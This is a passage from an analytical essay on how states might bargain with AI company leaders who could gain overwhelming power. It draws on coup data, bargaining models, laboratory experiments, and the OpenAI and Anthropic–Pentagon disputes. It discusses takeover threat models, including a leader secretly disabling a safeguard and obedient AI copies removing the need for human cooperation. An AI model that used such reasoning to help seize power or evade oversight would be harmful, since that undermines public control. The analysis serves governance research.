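Most of these devices have never had to restrain anyone with overwhelming power. Forethought concedes that methods for monitoring and enforcing an early deal would be relatively untested, and that the people in charge might find them too strange to use. Patell and Guest think the United States would be very unlikely to agree today to their more speculative proposals, such as escrow. Cotton-Barratt suspects that wise deals would look quite different from the ones Forethought describes. No one could fully test a device in advance, because a leader who behaves well under supervision may behave differently once they can escape it.

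Patell and Guest reply that a promise doesn't have to be completely reliable. Suppose a state thinks there is a 50% chance that AI can give anyone overwhelming power, an 80% chance that this company would get it if so, and an 80% chance that the company's leader would then use it to seize control. The chance of a seizure is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 32%, which is above the 25% at which the state in the earlier example would raid the company. If an inspection or a public promise reduced the chance that the leader would misuse the power from 80% to 60%, the chance of a seizure would fall to 24%, and the state would wait. If the state were certain that the company would gain overwhelming power, the inspection or promise would have to reduce the chance of misuse to 25%.

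A promise to share power may need to last only until others catch up. Forethought thinks two sides can accept an attractive enough deal despite some risk that it will collapse, especially if they can recover what they put into it.

This reassures the state, but the leader must also prefer the deal to attempting a seizure. An imperfect safeguard could be enough for that too. The leader at the start of this section had a 90% chance of success and would have gained 0.5 by breaking the deal. A safeguard that stopped 56% of otherwise successful attempts would reduce that chance to about 40%. A seizure would then be worth slightly less than the leader's share of 0.3, so a risk-neutral leader would keep the deal. But if the leader had secretly disabled the safeguard, their chance would still be 90%, and the state would have stopped preparing for an attempt.

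## What do coups, experiments and disputes at AI companies show?

Nobody has yet tried to seize control of transformative AI, so the evidence has to come from other conflicts. Coups are the closest historical cases. In laboratory experiments, researchers can change one obstacle to a deal at a time and see whether people fight more often. Disputes at AI companies have lower stakes, but some of the people in them could one day be in the lab leader's position.

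### How often coups succeed

Powell and Thyne (2011), in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, counted 457 coup attempts in 94 countries. Of these, 227 succeeded, or 49.7%. (This is Jonathan Powell, not Robert Powell, the bargaining theorist.)

Powell and Thyne count an event only if soldiers or other members of the state openly and illegally try to remove the head of government. An attempt succeeds if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. They built their list by merging 14 earlier datasets and checking the doubtful cases against newspapers and other records. They excluded about 800 supposed coups, including rumoured plots, rebel attacks, popular protests and self-coups, in which sitting leaders seize extra power. Their definition would also exclude President Yoon's declaration of martial law in South Korea.

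Success rates have not fallen since. Index on Censorship reports that Africa had 13 coup attempts from 2021 to 2023, eight of which succeeded. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, which uses broader definitions and goes back to 1945, lists 472 successful coups and 408 failed ones, a success rate of 54%. It also lists 281 conspiracies that never became attempts. If we count those as failures, the rate drops to 41%, and it would drop further if we could count undiscovered plots.

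None of these figures gives a lab leader's own chance of success, because people who attempt coups are not a random sample of those who might. Suppose 100 officers are considering a coup, and 90 of them have a 10% chance of success while the other ten have a 50% chance. If only those ten try, half of the attempts will succeed, although the average officer's chance is 14%. Coup plotters also start inside the state, often with troops under their command. In addition, seven days in office is far short of lasting control.

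The figures do suggest that some people will take enormous risks for power, since plotters who fail often face prison, exile or death. In the earlier formula for the leader's costs, k is how bad the punishment would be, as a share of the prize. A risk-neutral plotter with an even chance of success, no scruples and none of the prize already in hand would try if k was below 1. If the same person already held 30% of the prize, they would try only if k was below 0.4, because 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.3. A lighter punishment is therefore enough to deter a rich chief executive than a captain on a small salary would require.

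### Soldiers who bargain with rulers

An army can get its way without staging a coup. *Moral Hazard in Authoritarian Repression and the Fate of Dictators* (Svolik 2012) describes a case from Cuba in 1936. President Miguel Mariano Gómez had criticised the army's budget and vetoed a bill that would have given it a larger role in rural schools. The army's chief, Fulgencio Batista, asked Congress to impeach him. Congress expected a coup if it refused, so it removed the president, and his successor did what the army wanted. A dataset of only open, illegal attempts would miss this case, but in the bargaining model Congress surrendered to Batista because he would almost certainly have won.

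Svolik attributes such cases to a problem every dictator faces. The police can handle everyday repression, but only the army can put down an uprising of tens of thousands of people. An army with enough men and weapons to do that can also overthrow the dictator.

The outcome depends on how much the ruler needs the army. Tunisia's presidents minimized that need by relying on the police, and they kept the army small and poorly equipped and barred its members from the ruling party. When protests overwhelmed the police in the uprising that began in 2010, the army's chief of staff refused to help, and President Ben Ali fled. At the other extreme, a ruler who faces constant mass unrest has to give the army whatever it demands, as Cuba's governments did.

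Between these extremes, neither side knows how far it can push the other. Soldiers threaten to intervene, and the government sometimes defies them to find out whether they mean it. Svolik calls this brinkmanship bargaining. In Pakistan in 1998, the army chief proposed a council that would have given the army a permanent role in government. The prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, had just won a landslide and was able to force him to resign. A year later, Sharif was less popular. When he tried to dismiss the next army chief, Pervez Musharraf, the army overthrew him.

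Svolik (2013), in *Contracting on Violence*, predicts that armies will intervene most often where the threat of mass unrest is moderate, and reports that data from many countries support this. The result fits the hidden-information account of war, in which fights happen because one side tests the other and misjudges it. It also suggests that a more powerful lab leader would not always make open conflict more likely, though past a certain point this would be because the state had stopped resisting.

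A state that used a company's AI to defend its networks or direct its weapons would be in a similar position to Svolik's dictators. It could refuse the company's demands if it could switch suppliers in a week, but it would probably give in if its army could not operate without the company. The risky period would be in between, when the company was hard to replace but the state still thought it might manage without it. A state could copy Tunisia and keep such systems out of its defences, but it would then be weaker against foreign countries that used them.

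### Promises made during a crisis

Sometimes the two sides fully understand each other, but the threat that forces one of them to make concessions will soon disappear. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *A Theory of Political Transitions*, built a model of coups around this problem. In their model of democracy, a poor majority votes to tax a rich minority, and the rich can stage a coup to stop them. A coup destroys part of the year's income, so it costs less in a recession, when there is less income to destroy.

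Suppose that a rich family earns 100 in a normal year and 50 in a recession, and that one year in five brings a recession. Taxes, minus what the family gets back, take 4% of its income. A coup would destroy 40% of this year's income but end the taxes for good. If the family values each year's income 10% less than the previous year's, avoiding all future taxes is worth 32.4 to it today. In a normal year, a coup would cost it 40 and save it 4 in tax. The net loss of 36 is more than 32.4, so the family would put up with democracy. In a recession, the net loss would be only 20 − 2 = 18, which is less than 32.4, so it would support a coup.

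The poor would like to prevent this by promising lower taxes. If they suspended taxes in every recession, a coup during one would cost the family 20 but still save it 28.8 in later years, so the rich would stage one anyway. Permanently halving the tax rate would be enough to prevent it, because a coup would then cost the family 19 and save it only 16.2 in later years. But once the recession ended and a coup became expensive again, the poor would have no reason to keep the rate low. The rich can foresee this, so they stage the coup during the recession.

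Acemoglu and Robinson explain the spread of the vote in the same way. When the poor threaten a revolution, the elite can hand out money, but they may stop once the threat passes. Giving the poor the vote lets them set future taxes themselves. A lab leader with a short-lived advantage could likewise be offered a single payment or a lasting vote on the body that governs AI.

Some historical evidence supports the model. Acemoglu and Robinson cite two statistical studies that found coups more likely in recessions, and point to coups during economic trouble in Brazil in 1964, Chile in 1973 and Argentina in 1976. But recessions also make governments unpopular, which could lead to coups even if everybody trusted the government's promises. These explanations are hard to separate using the studies.

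In the model, reforms meant to make peace last can also provoke a coup. Land reform can make democracy safer, because voters in a more equal country have less reason to tax the rich heavily. But if landowners see the reform coming, they may stage a coup before it takes effect, as Acemoglu and Robinson think happened in Guatemala in 1954. A government that announced a plan to bring AI companies under public control in two years might run the same risk. It would be safer to take control quickly, or to tell the leaders of those companies at the outset what they could keep.

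### Joining the side that looks likely to win

In all these models, each side's chance of winning a fight depends on its strength. Naunihal Singh rejects this picture of coups in *Seizing Power* (2014). Singh studied coup attempts around the world and interviewed participants in Ghana. On Singh's account, most officers care less about who wins than about being on the winning side and keeping the army from fighting itself, so each tries to guess what the others will do.

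This explains why plotters are so eager to capture the radio or television station. If they confidently announce that they are already in control, every officer hears it and knows that the others have heard it too. Resistance then looks hopeless, so the officers give in and the plotters gain control. A small force can defeat a much larger one this way. Singh also finds that coups led by top commanders succeed more often than those led by junior officers. Commanders can call meetings and give orders that others expect everyone to follow.

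The Soviet coup of August 1991, by contrast, failed. The plotters held President Gorbachev for three days, but they looked nervous at their televised press conference, while Boris Yeltsin publicly defied them from the top of a tank. Soldiers who might have followed confident leaders hesitated.

A simple example shows how far this departs from the bargaining model. Suppose that an army has ten brigades, that a coup succeeds if at least six of them join it, and that each brigade wants only to be on the winning side. All ten will join if each expects the others to join, and all ten will stay loyal if each expects the others to stay loyal. The same brigades can therefore make a coup either certain to succeed or certain to fail, and nobody could predict which by counting their tanks.

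The two sides could still bargain if they agreed on how likely the brigades were to join, but bargaining might itself change that likelihood. If a government publicly offered a lab leader a large share of control, officers and officials might conclude that the leader was winning and switch sides, and the leader could then demand more. In the usual model, a concession is dangerous only if it hands over something useful in a fight, such as chips, whereas on Singh's account even a medal could be dangerous if everyone took it as a sign of weakness.

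Singh's theory may apply less well to AI systems. In a coup, a brigade commander has to guess what other commanders will do, but a million copies of an obedient model would follow orders regardless of who seemed to be winning. A leader with such an AI might need far less luck. The people who run power stations, banks and police forces would still watch each other to decide whom to support, but their choices would matter less the more of their work the AI could do.

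### Bargaining in the laboratory

Historical cases rarely have only one cause. A government that distrusts a rival usually also lacks information about it. Quek (2015), in *Rationalist Experiments on War*, used laboratory experiments to separate the effects of commitment problems and private information. Participants fought much more often when there was a commitment problem. When power was about to shift, adding private information did not significantly change how often they fought.

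Hidden information could still do harm. If distrust has already prevented most deals, secrets can prevent few others, but they might do more damage when power is stable. Quek also examined Japan's decision to attack the United States in 1941 to check whether the experimental result held for a real government.

In *The Political Coase Theorem*, Galiani, Torrens and Yanguas (2014) tested the related idea that people who can bargain freely should agree on policies that waste nothing, whoever holds power. They too found that commitment problems hinder such agreements.

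In *The Dark Side of the Future*, Tingley tested Fearon's model of preventive war directly. Seventy-two students played in pairs, half in each of two versions of the game. In each round, one player proposed how to divide a prize worth one point, and the other accepted or rejected the proposal. After a rejection, each player lost 0.2 points, and a lottery decided who got the prize in that round and all later ones. The player making the offers had a 30% chance of winning the lottery in the first round and a 70% chance from the second round on, so the other player was about to become much weaker. All the players knew these numbers and earned a dollar per point.

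The two versions differed only in the chance that the computer would continue the game after each round. This was 70% in the long version and 30% in the short one, so the games would last about 3.3 and 1.4 rounds on average.

Fearon's formula predicts that the weakening player will reject any first offer in the long version, but accept any first offer of at least 73% of the prize in the short version. In the long version, the player can expect about 2.13 points from rejecting the first offer. Accepting is worth at most 1.56, even if the offer is the entire prize, because later offers will be poor. In the short version, rejecting is worth only 0.8 and the future matters little.

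Each student played every other student in their session, then played them all again. The table gives the share of first-round offers the students rejected.

| First-round offers | Long version | Short version |
|---|---:|---:|
| All offers, first time through | 54% | 55% |
| All offers, second time through | 63% | 51% |
| Offers of 70% or more, second time through | 61% | 35% |

The first time students played, the length of the game made almost no difference overall to how often they rejected offers. The second time, their rejection rate was 12 percentage points higher in the long version, although a gap that large could arise by chance about 8% of the time if length had no effect. The evidence is stronger for generous offers, where the gap was 26 points and chance would produce one that large less than 1% of the time.

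Experience seems to have brought the students closer to the theory, but they were still far from it. In the model, players reject every offer in the long version and none in the short one. The students rejected about half in the short version. One reason is that offers averaged only 63% the second time through, when the other player needed 73% according to the model. But students also rejected about a third of the offers of 70% or more, most of which they should have accepted.

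The theory correctly predicted what makes conflict more likely, but underestimated how much conflict would occur without those causes. Even if a lab leader had no reason to distrust a state, the state could still offer too little, or the leader could refuse a reasonable offer.

Tingley's result also suggests that patience can make conflict more likely. When two sides profit from repeated trade, as in Salib and Goldstein's proposal for AI rights, caring about the future gives them a reason to cooperate. In Tingley's game, it gives the weakening side a reason to fight, because a bad settlement would last longer. A lab leader who cared about the next thousand years might therefore cooperate well while their position was secure but become dangerous when it began to weaken.

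These experiments are better evidence about incentives than about leaders. Tingley's students lost a dollar or two by fighting, never met their opponents and did not risk prison. Tingley leaves open whether political leaders would behave the same way, but sees no clear reason why they would do the opposite. The players also knew their exact odds, and a computer carried out the lottery, so nobody could misjudge the odds or reject the result.

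### Who would control OpenAI?

The following three disputes can show how real leaders with a great deal at stake bargain over control of AI when they have reason to distrust each other. All three were lawful conflicts, fought through contracts, votes, resignations and lawsuits, and none was an attempted seizure. They therefore cannot show how likely a seizure is to succeed, or whether someone who could carry one out would accept a deal instead.

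OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit, with Elon Musk as its largest early donor. By the summer of 2017, Musk and three other founders, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, had concluded that it would need far more money for computing power than donations could provide. They discussed setting up a for-profit company but could not agree on who would control it. Many of their emails later became public in court filings and on OpenAI's website.

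Musk wanted to be chief executive and to have initial control of the board. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", but that this would change quickly as the board grew to about 12 people. In September, Sutskever and Brockman replied that the structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk had told them he did not want such control, but they answered that the negotiation had shown how important control was to him, and that it was a bad idea to create a structure in which he could become a dictator if he chose to. In the same email, they asked Altman why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him.

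This is close to a textbook commitment problem. Musk offered to share power later in return for having it now, and the others could not be sure he would still want to once the company was powerful. They weren't accusing him of lying, and even a sincere promise would have worried them because nothing would have held him to it.

Each side could also manage without a deal. Musk could stop giving money and develop AI at Tesla, his car company. The others could look for new donors or investors, or leave and start their own company. Musk ended the talks the same day. He told them either to do something on their own or to continue as a nonprofit, and said he would stop funding OpenAI until they firmly committed to staying. They said they would continue with the nonprofit. He left the board in February 2018, after arguing that OpenAI should become part of Tesla.

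The two sides also disagreed about how well OpenAI would do alone. In December 2018, Musk wrote that without a dramatic change, OpenAI had a 0% chance of being relevant next to Google's AI work. If he already believed something like this in 2017, he would have thought the others needed him badly and he could ask for a lot. The others evidently thought their prospects were better.

Musk also had reason for distrust. In private notes from November 2017, later disclosed in a lawsuit, Brockman wrote that he did not want to say they were committed to the nonprofit, because it would be a lie if they became a for-profit company three months later. OpenAI set up a for-profit business in 2019. It has said that Musk's lawyers took the notes out of context.

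Musk sued in 2024, arguing that the others had betrayed the charitable purpose for which he gave the money. In May 2026 a jury found that he had sued too late, and the judge accepted its finding, so the case ended without deciding whether anyone had broken a promise. A court had been available the whole time, but it could not give Musk the assurance he wanted in 2017.

### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

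On 17 November 2023, four members of OpenAI's board dismissed Altman as chief executive. The board said he had not been "consistently candid" with it, but gave no details. It had the legal power to dismiss him because it controlled the nonprofit that controlled the company.

Altman had a strong alternative because Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered to hire him and any employees who wanted to follow. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned and reinstated him. The directors could have let them go and kept control of a company with few employees left.

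Altman returned as chief executive five days after his dismissal, without his board seat, and agreed to an outside investigation. Three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board. In March 2024 the investigators concluded that the board had acted within its authority but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal, and he rejoined the board.

A settlement like this would have been less damaging on the first day, before anyone had threatened to leave. It didn't happen then partly because the directors were afraid to warn Altman. Helen Toner, one of the four, later said they had been sure that he would do everything he could to undermine them if he had any idea what was coming. From their point of view, striking first gave them a large advantage that they would lose by negotiating.

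The directors also seem to have badly misjudged how the staff would react, though it isn't clear that anyone, including the staff, knew this in advance. Signing the letter was risky for the first few people but carried almost no risk for the last few hundred, much like joining a coup in Singh's account. Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman, signed it too. Employees also had money at stake, because they were about to sell some of their shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion.

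OpenAI's board had the power to dismiss Altman, but that power was of little use when nearly all the staff refused to accept the decision. Other safeguards built into company structures may fail in the same way. The staff could save Altman only because OpenAI could not function without them. At a company where AI did most of the research, a letter from 700 employees might not help a dismissed chief executive.

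### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026, the AI company Anthropic and the Pentagon bargained openly over how the military could use Anthropic's model Claude. Anthropic had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, and Claude was already in use on classified networks. The Pentagon wanted the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose, while Anthropic wanted to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

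The Pentagon could turn to other companies or take more forceful action. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, threatened to use a law that lets the government direct private production for national defence. He also threatened to label Anthropic a risk to the military's supply chain, which would stop military contractors from using Claude in their Pentagon work. Anthropic could give up the contract and go to court. It had plenty of other customers, though some also worked for the military.

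The two sides did not reach an agreement by Hegseth's deadline of 27 February. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, giving the Pentagon and some others six months to phase them out, and Hegseth announced the supply-chain label. Anthropic sued in March. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures, finding that they were probably illegal retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate version of the label while it considered the case.

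Distrust explains more of this dispute than hidden information, which explains little because both sides had stated their demands and threats in public. Each may still have expected the other to give way at the last moment. The Pentagon said that it had no interest in either of the two uses, and that mass surveillance was already illegal. If so, neither side would have lost much by giving way over a written ban. The ban mattered because plans and laws can change. Anthropic worried about what a future official might do with Claude, while Pentagon officials worried that a company with a veto might use it in the middle of a military operation.

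Within hours of the deadline, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon, which it said allowed all lawful uses while protecting against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Anthropic might not have considered those protections strong enough, but the agreement shows that other terms were possible, since the Pentagon would accept some wording on both subjects. It also left the Pentagon with less need to compromise with Anthropic.

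The dispute is closer to Svolik's brinkmanship than to a seizure. The Pentagon relied on Claude enough to want months to replace it, but it had other suppliers and could risk testing whether Anthropic would back down. Anthropic's only threat was to withhold its product, and it took its complaint to a court that could overrule the government. A lab leader in the model would threaten to take the government's power, and a state that believed the threat would be unlikely to set a public deadline and wait for it to expire.
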